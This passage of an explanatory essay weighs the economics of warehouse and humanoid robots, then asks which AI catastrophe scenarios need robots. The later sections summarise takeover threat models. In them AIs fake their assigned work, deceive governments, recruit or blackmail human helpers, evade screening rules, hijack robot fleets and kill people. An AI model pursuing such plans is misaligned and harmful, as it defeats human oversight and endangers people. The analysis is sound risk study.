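| Change to the second case | Payback time |
|---|---|
| No change | 120 weeks |
| $30,000 installed instead of $90,000 | 33 weeks |
| Full human speed instead of half | 37 weeks |
| No supervisor | 63 weeks |
| 168 hours a week instead of 112 | 72 weeks |
| No maintenance | 89 weeks |

The lower price helps most, but it is a threefold change, while speed only doubles. For a change of the same proportion, speed matters more, since halving the price would give 51 weeks, compared with 37 for doubling the speed.

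At 30% of human speed, the bottom of UBTech's range, the robot would take almost 23 years to pay for itself. Below about 28%, it would never pay for itself, because the supervisor and maintenance would cost more than its work was worth. If each supervisor oversaw only two robots, that would be true even at half of human speed.

Sales of cheap humanoids suggest that price isn't currently the main obstacle. Unitree's humanoids sold for about $25,000 on average in 2025, less than the robot in Binder's example. Only about 9% of the more than 5,500 the company sold went into industrial use, while over 70% went to universities and research institutions, according to Interesting Engineering.

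Binder's example is about a future AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, so the slowness of today's robots doesn't refute it. But current commercial prices are far from his numbers. Digit costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. The yearly fee is 16% of the price including deployment, close to the 15% assumed above.

If Digit worked as fast as a $30-an-hour employee for 112 hours a week, with no supervisor, it would pay for itself in about 82 weeks (1.6 years). At half speed, it would take 4.3 years, and Agility assumes the robot lasts only five years. At half speed and with one supervisor for every five robots, it would take more than 13 years.

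Before these prices were public, The Robot Report reported that Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said the company was aiming for payback in under two years, compared with a worker who costs $30 an hour. To meet that target at these prices, Digit would have to work about 94 hours a week at full human speed without a supervisor. Tinelli suggests that a deployable robot should pay for itself within 10 to 12 months.

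### An old robot that Amazon kept running

Tina (2026), in *Bellum Longum et Desertum*, gives a rare account of a robot's later years in service. Tina, a former product manager at Amazon Robotics, looked after the R-CE, a heavy-duty drive unit that Kiva was already marketing in 2007. Amazon began using it in 2013 in warehouses for bulky items such as dog food, and stopped making it in 2015, when a successor was ready. Some parts of the business switched to the new model, but the warehouses for bulky goods kept the R-CE because it still worked.

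The early units had faults nobody had foreseen. After some frightening but harmless incidents, Amazon recalled drive units from across the country during its busiest season to make emergency changes. Months later, engineers found they had overcorrected and had to modify the robots again. The R-CE then ran safely for years.

Amazon designs its drive units to last ten years, but it had no regular process for reviewing old models. Tina's instructions were to "just keep them running". Nobody noticed when the design turned ten in 2017, and the robots were still working after the pandemic lockdowns. By then Tina had written requirements for a replacement, and the calculations supported it, but nobody took up the proposal, partly because maintaining old robots produces no new saving for a manager to report.

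The R-CE shows that a simple robot can last long enough to repay its cost many times over. Much also depends on the owner. Amazon could recall its robots and redesign them because it had bought their manufacturer. A small warehouse with 20 robots from a startup might not be able to get spare parts if the startup closed.

### Why Starship's robots spread slowly

Starship's delivery robots are wheeled boxes that carry food along pavements at about four miles an hour. People load and unload them, so the robots don't have to handle anything. Lee visited the robots at George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger, but most places still didn't have the robots.

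Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, that they still needed people to maintain them, and that profit margins were low. Starship Technologies' own numbers fit the explanation that margins were low. The company had completed 7.1 million deliveries by the end of 2024 and 9.6 million a year later. According to its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), it now has more than 3,000 robots, and each delivery costs $3 to $4 less than one by a human courier.

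A fleet of 3,000 robots making 2.5 million deliveries a year averages only a little over two deliveries per robot per day. If each delivery saves $3 to $4, a robot saves about $2,500 to $3,300 a year. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the fleet was probably smaller for much of 2025. But even if this saving is already net of all costs, it is a small return for setting up charging, repairs and permission to operate in a new town.

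Starship says its robots drive without active human supervision. Jaimin (2026) points out in *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot* that neither Starship nor its competitor Serve Robotics discloses how often remote staff have to step in. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much human labour the robots save.

In June 2026, Starship Technologies announced that it would close its operations on American campuses. It plans to move more than 1,200 robots to grocery delivery, where it sees more value (Starship Technologies, 2026). It already makes about a fifth of grocery deliveries in Finland. So the robots can succeed commercially, but the company took years to find out where.

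### Who bears the risk when a robot is leased?

A customer who doesn't want to risk $220,000 on an unproven machine can rent one instead, which the industry calls robots-as-a-service. Crowe sets out indicative prices for buying and renting, taken from Agility's accounts.

| | Buying a Digit | Leasing a Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $200,000 | Included |
| Deployment | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Yearly fee | $36,000 | $102,000 |
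| Total over five years | $400,000 | $535,000 |

Leasing costs about a third more, and in return Agility takes on much of the risk. Agility owns the robot, so it loses money if the robot needs a lot of repairs, becomes obsolete early, or comes back after three years and no new customer wants it. The customer still bears the risk of having too little work for the robot, because the monthly fee is $8,500 whether the robot works one shift or three.

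Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, calculates how many hours Digit must work to justify that fee. Warehouse labour costs an employer about $24 to $28 an hour, including either taxes and benefits or an agency's markup. A Digit that works one shift, five days a week, costs about $49 an hour. To match the cost of labour, it must work around 330 hours a month, or two shifts, assuming it works as fast as a person. At half that speed, it would have to run for about 650 hours a month, or more than 21 hours a day.

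Other contracts could divide the risk differently. If the customer paid by the hour, the supplier would lose income whenever the robot was idle or broken, but the customer would still pay for slow work. Payment per bin moved would make the supplier bear the cost of slowness and failed attempts too. A supplier's willingness to accept payment per task is therefore good evidence that it trusts its robot.

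The supplier also has to pay for the robots before the rent comes in. The parts for each Digit cost about $150,000, and servicing it costs Agility about $15,000 a year. After servicing costs, the rent takes about 21 months to cover the parts. Agility has an order worth more than $300 million to lease 1,000 robots to one customer for three years, subject to milestones. The parts for those robots would cost about $150 million at current prices.

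Agility's assumption that a robot lasts five years is also unproven. In 2025, the company reduced the book value of its assets, mostly robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million. Sankar suspects it was retiring older robots early. Agility's sales that year were $1.8 million, and its operating loss was $140 million. Most of that loss is the cost of building a company, so it is a poor measure of the profit on each robot, but leasing has not yet brought in much money.

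### A simpler machine plus a person

Lee argues that for most tasks, a cheaper and more durable robot can already do about 90% of the work if a person puts the box of parts next to it. Carscoops reports that Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, goes further and says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

Suppose a job takes 80 hours of labour a week at $30 an hour, or $2,400 a week. A single-purpose machine costs $30,000 installed and does 90% of the work, and a person does the rest. After annual maintenance at 15% of the installed cost, it saves about $2,073 a week and pays for itself in 14 or 15 weeks. A general robot costs $90,000 and does the whole job at full human speed without supervision. After maintenance at the same rate, it saves about $2,140 a week and pays for itself in 42 weeks.

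The general robot looks like a reasonable investment on its own, but it costs $60,000 more than the simpler machine and saves only another $67 a week. The buyer would need 17 years to recover the extra money.

This comparison assumes that the person can do something useful with the other 72 hours. That is realistic in a large warehouse, where one worker can load ten machines, but a small workshop might have to pay someone to stand beside a single machine all day, and then the simpler machine would save almost nothing. A general robot is also worth more if it can switch to another job when the first one runs out.

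Purchases so far mostly favour simpler machines. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which only moves boxes, had unloaded more than 50 million of them by December 2026 (Henry-Fellows, 2026, *US autonomous robot passes 50 million boxes unloaded*). Digit had moved just over 100,000 bins for the warehouse operator GXO by late 2025. Those totals cover different numbers of robots and different periods, so they don't show which robot is faster, but they do show that customers have given Stretch far more work. General Motors' product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are", and the company is testing robots that have arms and hands but don't walk.

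### Would larger numbers make robots cheap to run?

Binder replies that these costs are high because the industry still makes few robots. A humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, so he expects it to cost tens of thousands of dollars if it is built in similar numbers. Agility hopes to cut the cost of Digit's parts to $30,000 once it builds 10,000 robots a year.

Shared models could reduce the other costs. When a company improves its model, every robot can receive the update, spreading the cost of training over the whole fleet. Better models would also make the robots work faster and need less help. If Cotra and Binder are right that control is the main bottleneck, much of this improvement could come without new hardware.

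If the robot in the second case cost $30,000 instead of $90,000, worked at 80% of human speed, and shared a supervisor with 19 others, its payback time would fall from 120 weeks to about 12. No single improvement in the earlier table shortens the payback time nearly as much.

Site work is harder to make cheaper, because every old building is different. Adding the $20,000 that Agility charges buyers for deployment would raise the 12 weeks to 21. Binder expects companies to stop fitting robots into workplaces designed for people and instead, for example, attach tools directly to robot arms so that no hand has to grip them. That would help most in new factories, because existing ones would have to pay for the conversion.

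Larger fleets should also reveal rare faults sooner, but slow wear takes longer to discover. If a joint typically fails after three years, engineers may need about three years of use to find out, unless an accelerated laboratory test reveals the problem first.

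## Which AI catastrophe scenarios need robots?

Only one of the main catastrophe scenarios clearly requires robots that can do most manual work, the one in which an AI kills everyone and then keeps the world running for itself. The others also involve physical work, but people, drones or equipment already connected to a network could do enough of it. The slowness and unreliability of today's robots therefore limit the first scenario far more than the others.

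Public estimates of AI risk tend to blur this difference. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who give a "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Better robots could make extinction considerably more likely while hardly affecting the odds of losing control.

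The table lists the minimum robotic capability each scenario needs. *Mobile machines* are drones and vehicles that can travel, watch and carry things but can't manipulate objects. *General manipulation* means robots that could do most manual jobs in places that haven't been set up for robots.

| Scenario | Physical work involved | Least it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Digital attack on infrastructure | Operating switches, pumps and valves that are already on a network | No robots |
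| People use AI to build weapons | Getting materials, making the weapon, using it | No robots, because the attackers do the work |
| Seizure of power through automated armed forces | Watching, threatening and killing people; upkeep of the machines | Mobile machines, plus some loyal technicians |
| Gradual loss of human influence | None at first; most manual work in the extreme version | No robots at first; general manipulation in the extreme version |
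| Takeover with people kept as workers | Mining, building, repairing, and enforcing orders | No robots if enough people obey; otherwise mobile machines |
| Extinction caused by someone or something that doesn't need to survive it | Making and spreading the means of killing, and reaching isolated survivors | Human helpers, and probably mobile machines |
| Extinction followed by an AI-run world | All of the above, then every job that keeps AI running | General manipulation |

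Capable robots would make almost all of these easier. The minimum also rises if the people a plan relies on refuse to help.

### Destroying takes less skill than maintaining

A drone that attacks a power line only has to reach it. To repair the line, someone has to bring the right parts, remove the broken ones, and lift, bolt and connect the new ones. As with warehouse robots, a machine can make much larger errors when travelling than when handling objects and still succeed.

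Machines built to travel also far outnumber those built to handle objects. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, counts millions of robots already in use, including drones and driverless cars. Factories make millions of drones, whereas Amazon has only several thousand robot arms that grasp goods.

Reliability also matters less to an attacker. If each of 20 drones has an independent 20% chance of getting through, at least one gets through about 99% of the time. A repair robot that has to complete 20 steps in a row, with a 95% chance of success at each, finishes the job only 36% of the time. Unlike a single-use drone, the repair robot also has to keep working for years.

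An AI that aims to survive can't yet do without people, because they provide the power, cooling and replacement parts that its chips need. This dependence wouldn't deter an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, or one that wrongly believes it could manage without people. It also wouldn't deter a human attacker, who doesn't need the data centres to keep running.

The lack of capable robots gives a far-sighted AI a reason to keep people alive, but it doesn't remove the AI's ability to kill them. That reason weakens as robots improve.

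### Network attacks and help with weapons

In 2015 a Russian military unit hacked Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. An attacker with this kind of access can sometimes damage equipment, for example by letting it overheat, and repairing it takes much longer than switching the power back on. An AI could do the same, and better robot hands would add little to such an attack. They would help the defenders more, who have to send technicians to fix the damage.

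Axios describes two broad paths to catastrophe: people turning powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. On the first path, the AI supplies knowledge and people do the physical work. How much the AI helps depends on whether a lack of knowledge was holding the attackers back. Making a dangerous weapon also takes materials, equipment, repeated tests and practical skills learned by doing. Someone without those skills gains less from a good plan, and today's robots couldn't do the work for them.

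More capable robots could remove that obstacle, so this threat could get worse as robots improve even though it doesn't depend on them. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk.

### How an AI without a body could win

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even AIs no cleverer than people might be numerous enough to defeat humanity without an army of robots.

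In his example, an AI can do anything a remote worker can. He assumes that training it takes about 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to roughly 300 million copies working for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. He compares the copies to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

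People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would first need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run computers and factories safely. Human allies, motivated by greed, fear or the hope of good treatment later, could rent or buy one for them, and it would look like ordinary human property. Or the AIs could keep using a company's servers while faking the work they were supposed to do. From either base, they could earn money, expand and recruit more allies.

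Karnofsky suggests AIs could take the final step with overwhelming amounts of military equipment, control over other people's equipment, an extremely powerful weapon such as an engineered pathogen, or some combination. Only the first needs large numbers of robots or automated factories. But he expects AIs to be operating many cars, robots and military drones by then, because companies and governments will find it useful. If capable robots remain scarce, AIs will have fewer machines to turn against people and will depend on human allies for longer, giving those allies more chances to realise what is happening and back out.

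Critics say such stories treat building things as mostly a matter of thinking. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A new weapon needs precision factories, particular raw materials and repeated testing. The critics also doubt that extra thinking would speed up science much, because the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years without an obvious acceleration in progress.

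They also question whether an AI could lead large numbers of people while appearing only on a screen. If it used a human front man, it would depend on that person to keep its followers loyal. Governments could freeze its money and blockade any territory it held.

The objection about building is the most convincing, because an AI that designs a part in seconds still has to wait for someone to machine and test it. But the F-35's 15 years partly reflect the pace of peacetime weapons programmes. AI 2027, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, instead takes as its model the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. The objection is also weak against plans that use existing weapons and factories or consist mainly of hacking.

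The argument from academic papers is weaker. AIs that think and communicate faster than people do could build on one another's ideas faster, except in fields where testing each idea takes a month-long experiment.

According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, but the list doesn't include robotic manipulation.

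### Armed forces that need fewer soldiers

Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence has protected citizens, because states that relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service had a reason to educate them and extend their political rights. An army of machines would remove part of that reason. It would also remove a safeguard against coups, which is that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

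Such an army is closer to existing technology than a household robot is. Drones can watch a city and attack people in it without picking anything up. They can't search a flat or repair themselves, so some soldiers and technicians would still have to cooperate.

A coup could become much easier long before anyone automated the last military job. As an invented example, suppose it normally takes 50,000 soldiers to hold a capital city. If machines replaced 45,000 of them and needed one technician for every ten soldiers replaced, the plotters would have to secure the loyalty of 5,000 soldiers and 4,500 technicians, or 9,500 people instead of 50,000.

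The plotter could be a person or an AI. In AI 2027, an American AI convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and a Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. American commanders overcome their reluctance to take people out of the loop, and both governments hand over weapons that the AIs would otherwise have had to capture.

### Losing influence without an attack

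Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about a slower process that doesn't need a hostile AI. Companies and governments could hand over work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until people no longer have much influence over the economy, the state or their culture.

People now influence the economy deliberately, for example through votes, strikes and boycotts, and also without trying, because firms need workers and workers spend their wages. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI did the work, wages would shrink and people would lose both kinds of influence. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens.

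In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. This could happen without robots because investment, hiring, lobbying, news and entertainment are information work, most of which AI could take over through software people already use.

In the extreme version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might also stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive. This version requires many capable robots, because an economy that let its workers go hungry would need something else to mine, build and repair. Until those robots exist, farmers and electricians keep their wages and their power to strike.

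That protection could end once robots can do most manual work, even if they can't do all of it. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This matters most for the extreme version, which needs that progress in robotics as well as software. If robotics lagged 20 years behind the rest of AI, people would have 20 more years of bargaining power in which to change course. However, economies have often relied on the labour of people with no political rights, so being needed for manual work doesn't guarantee much influence.

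### Ruling people instead of killing them

An AI wouldn't have to kill many people to take control. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND by the Existential Risk Observatory, gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940. The country surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of its 9 million people, or about one in 8,000.

The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. An AI would need an equally credible threat, such as control over weapons or the electricity supply, and people or machines to enforce its orders afterwards. Automated armed forces could provide the threat and the enforcement, so this scenario might need drones. But it wouldn't need robots that can run a power station, because the people who do that now would still be alive.

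The Observatory also argues that an AI in control would have no reason to hurry. It could cause human extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. It might keep people working for decades while robots improved. Limited robots could then delay extinction for a long time without preventing the takeover.

### Killing everyone

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could kill every human, but not whether it would want to. Its lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, summarises the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

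The team expects some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Pathogens were harder to rule out as a cause of extinction. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, and the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

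Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people.

Robots matter most for the last of these and could also replace some of the human help. For pathogens, an AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics", according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). People could help with the preparations, but they would be dying by the time the AI had to find the last survivors. According to the report, the infrastructure that AI depends on would probably shut down at about that point.

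The greenhouse gases are different, because they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped. In The Sociable's account, an AI would have to get people to do an enormous amount of chemical manufacturing without knowing its purpose, and escape international monitoring while they did it. The account doesn't include surviving without people among the minimum requirements for this scenario, so Vermeer's fourth requirement may not apply to every method.

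The requirements also depend on what counts as extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes events that kill "almost all" humans. A disaster with 800,000 survivors would meet that definition but fail RAND's test. The robots in RAND's pathogen scenario mainly deal with the survivors, so a catastrophe of almost the same size could need far fewer robots, or none.

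Even the search for survivors might not require robots that can manipulate objects. A commenter on the Observatory's reply, who otherwise defends much of RAND's approach, thinks existing drones could do some of the work for which RAND assumes capable robots. That seems plausible for reaching remote places, but less so for finding people in bunkers or keeping the drones charged and repaired after the grid fails.

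The Observatory also criticizes RAND for examining only three methods, when a far more intelligent AI might think of others. This is a fair objection to any conclusion that extinction would be very hard to cause. But an AI that wanted to outlive us would still need its hardware maintained, whatever method it used.

### Killing everyone and carrying on

Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* states the dependence on robots most directly. An AI could kill everyone without robots, but it would destroy itself too. It could rule the world without robots by enslaving people. To rule a world without people, it would need robotic infrastructure that doesn't depend on them.

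Turchin then describes how this could happen without superintelligence or microscopic self-replicating machines, which many readers consider unlikely. First, an AI takes power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a politician. It then has robots build more robots there, mostly underground. Finally, it attacks everyone else with pathogens, nuclear weapons and drone swarms.

Turchin considers the second step the most dangerous for the AI, because other countries could discover the robot economy and bomb it before it was finished. It would have to grow until it was comparable to the whole world economy, and its hardest task would be making chips. Turchin guesses that construction might take about a year, which looks far too short. If the robot economy started at a thousandth the size of the world economy, it would have to double about ten times in that year, or once every five weeks.

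AI 2027 allows more time, and its robots don't have to be built in secret because people want them. After the American and Chinese AIs talk their governments into an arms race, both countries set up special economic zones where an AI plans the construction. Displaced workers come for the high salaries and follow the AI's instructions. Most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories.

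By the end of 2028 in the story, the zones produce a million robots a month, a rate of 12 million a year, which is roughly 20 times the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. The AIs then agree on a joint successor, which continues to cure diseases and pay people generous incomes while the zones spread around the world. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons only in mid-2030, when people are in the way of further expansion. Drones hunt down the few survivors.

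In AI 2027, robots can already do people's work by the time the AI kills everyone, so the killing doesn't endanger the AI. The months spent building those robots also make people less wary, because they trust the AI more the longer it goes without betraying them. Turchin expects a robot economy to provoke an attack, whereas the one in AI 2027 makes investors rich. Which is more realistic depends on whether governments would see a booming robot industry as a threat, and today they mostly compete to have one.

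Neither story explains how robots would improve enough to do nearly all the world's work. Turchin assumes recursive building would achieve this, and AI 2027 assumes superintelligent designers would. If robots took much longer to become reliable than either story assumes, this scenario would be delayed more than any other in the table, because every later step depends on reliable robots.

### Robots as targets and tools

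If few capable robots are in use, there are few to hijack. Vermeer and colleagues warn of the opposite situation, in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving a hostile person, state or AI. The attacker wouldn't have to build or buy the robots, because homes and businesses would already own them.

Shared software updates help robots improve quickly, but anyone who gained control of the update channel could reach a company's whole fleet.

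How much harm hijacked robots could do depends on the attacker. Vermeer and colleagues think a lone criminal might use them to stalk or assault someone, or at worst to cause a mass-casualty event. Organised groups could cause several such events, and a hostile state or an AI acting on its own could attack an entire country. In their example, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach damages oil and gas stores and disrupts a third of America's container-shipping capacity, while driverless vehicles block the roads that emergency services need.

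Mobile machines could do most of that, although someone would have to load them with explosives. Robots with good hands could do the loading too. The paper's worst case is a robot that can move around, handle objects and run a very capable AI on its own computer, so cutting it off from the network might not stop it.

Few robots fit this description today, so a mass hijacking now would be dangerous chiefly because of the cars and drones.

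Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. For now this limit costs buyers little, because simpler machines are usually the better investment. It would be harder to insist on if general robots became cheap.

They also suggest allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station. This would stop someone from reprogramming it in the middle of a job. But it wouldn't help if an attacker had broken into the manufacturer and sent the malicious update through the official channel.

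Officials don't seem ready for such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which analysts and current and former officials played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack through driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators attribute it to uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

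Participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to contain it. They also asked whether the United States could shut down only the most dangerous machines, or coordinate a shutdown at all.

The exercise assumed that the attack was possible, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is. But Vermeer and colleagues do identify a problem that would grow with the number of robots. If robots take over much of the work of repairing infrastructure, there may be too few trained people left to do it. A country in that position could find it very hard to switch its robots off.

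## Could people do an AI's physical work?

An AI that needs something carried, mixed or repaired could get a person to do it, through payment, persuasion, deception or threats, instead of waiting for better robots. AI agents have begun hiring people for errands and shop work, so small jobs are clearly feasible. Large projects are much harder, unless they look legitimate enough for people to work on them openly.

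Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. How well this would work depends on why the people help. Contractors may not know what a job is for, allies know and want to help, and coerced workers are afraid to refuse. The staff of a government or company may be following human bosses who took an AI's advice.

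### Contractors who don't know what the job is for

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can advertise jobs for people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes an advertisement from February 2026 that asked someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. An agent called Clawdia apparently posted it, although a person may have been behind the account.

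*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 jobs visible on the site on 20 February. About a third came through software connections rather than the ordinary web page, which suggests automation but doesn't prove it. The median pay was $25. One job offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the GPS location attached, and another was to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them. An automated system posted seven jobs that involved phoning an organisation, such as a public library, and sending the answers back to a computer.

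Very little of this was physical work. Only 14 of the jobs required someone to be at a particular place, and employers had filled less than 3% of the 12,049 openings. The study doesn't show that anyone delivered the Pepsi. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but that is the number of people who have signed up, not the number of jobs completed.

Workers on the site can't tell whether their employer is an AI. The site's records label 300 of the 303 employers as human, including all that used a software connection. Krook explains that a worker's criminal liability probably depends on what they knew, because the law treats someone who unknowingly carries out another's crime as an "innocent agent". A worker who asks no questions may therefore be in less legal danger than one who does. Krook proposes making workers liable for risks that are common knowledge, whatever they intended,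 which would give them a reason to ask questions.

An AI could also divide a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless, but someone has to assemble them, and that person sees much more than the couriers do. Websites can also screen for suspicious jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to move the conversation to another app, and caught 51 abusive jobs with one false alarm. A capable AI could get around such rules by rewording its advertisements.

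### Allies, and how persuasive AI is

An ally can do things that a stranger hired for $25 won't, such as sign a lease, store equipment for months or lie to an inspector. To get allies, an AI has to find sympathetic people or persuade others.

AI is already better than experts at persuading people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, AI systems and 56 elite debaters tried to change people's views on policy questions that the debaters had chosen and researched in advance. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

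In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

Giving away 21 pence asks much less of a person than hiding laboratory equipment, and the AI's effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new donation. An AI would probably have to keep talking to its allies for as long as it needed them.

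The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. So it might lose much of its advantage on the phone, where it has to speak at a pace people can follow. More worryingly, when more of their partner's claims were false, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

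Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people without telling them. The study gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot, which for some of them argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this changed support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

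The covert method failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. The group still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than others did and was less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could catch a covert campaign by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. However, they deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and a model trained to persuade might do better.

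So an AI that wants allies would probably have to ask for help fairly openly, at least in private. But it doesn't need to persuade the average person. Suppose it approaches a million people and one in 10,000 agrees to help. It gains 100 allies, but if one in 1,000 of the others reports the approach, the authorities receive about 1,000 reports. It would do better to look for people who are already sympathetic.

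Such people may not be very useful. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his chatbot companion on the app Replika that he was going to assassinate the Queen. According to Krook, it replied "That's very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. He entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, and police arrested him there. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. The case is evidence that a chatbot can encourage someone who is already willing, but Chail was mentally ill and brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so it doesn't show that a chatbot can recruit a competent person.

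### Workers who are afraid to refuse

An AI without a body could blackmail people into doing physical work, because blackmail requires only information. But it works only on people with something to hide, and any of them can go to the police or do the work badly on purpose.

Forcing a whole workforce to obey also takes enforcers. If the AI needed one guard for every ten workers, it would need 1,000 guards for 10,000 workers, and it would have to keep the guards loyal too. Armed drones could replace only some of the guards, and the drones would still need technicians. An AI that controlled the electricity or the banks could cut people off without sending anyone, but cold and hungry workers would be worse at jobs such as running a power station.

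Cheap surveillance would help an AI coerce workers, because it could watch every one of them through a camera all day, which no human overseer can do. It would still struggle to tell whether a worker had left a bolt loose deliberately or through carelessness. Coercion therefore looks more useful to an AI that already holds power than to one trying to get it.

### Organisations that take an AI's advice

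An AI that advises a government or a large company only has to convince a few people. The organisation then provides the workers, the money, the permits and, in a government's case, the police. The workers are doing an ordinary job, and their bosses may believe in the project.

A small example comes from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. Its agent Luna manages a shop in San Francisco. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs had prompted the recommendation by telling Luna to look up an attendance policy it had written and then lost track of. They reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

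This kind of help looks the best suited of the four to a large project. A company can build a data centre or a robot factory without arousing much suspicion, while a secret workshop has to hide its deliveries and electricity use. The AIs in AI 2027 rely on this kind of help.

The AI's advice has to keep looking good to the organisation. Managers can ask an outside expert or a different AI for a second opinion, and auditors, courts and rivals may object. These checks work best against plans with a strange component, such as a chemical plant that makes something nobody wants to buy. They are much weaker against a plan to build useful things, such as robots or drones, that an AI could misuse later.

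### Cameras, earpieces and a tenfold gain

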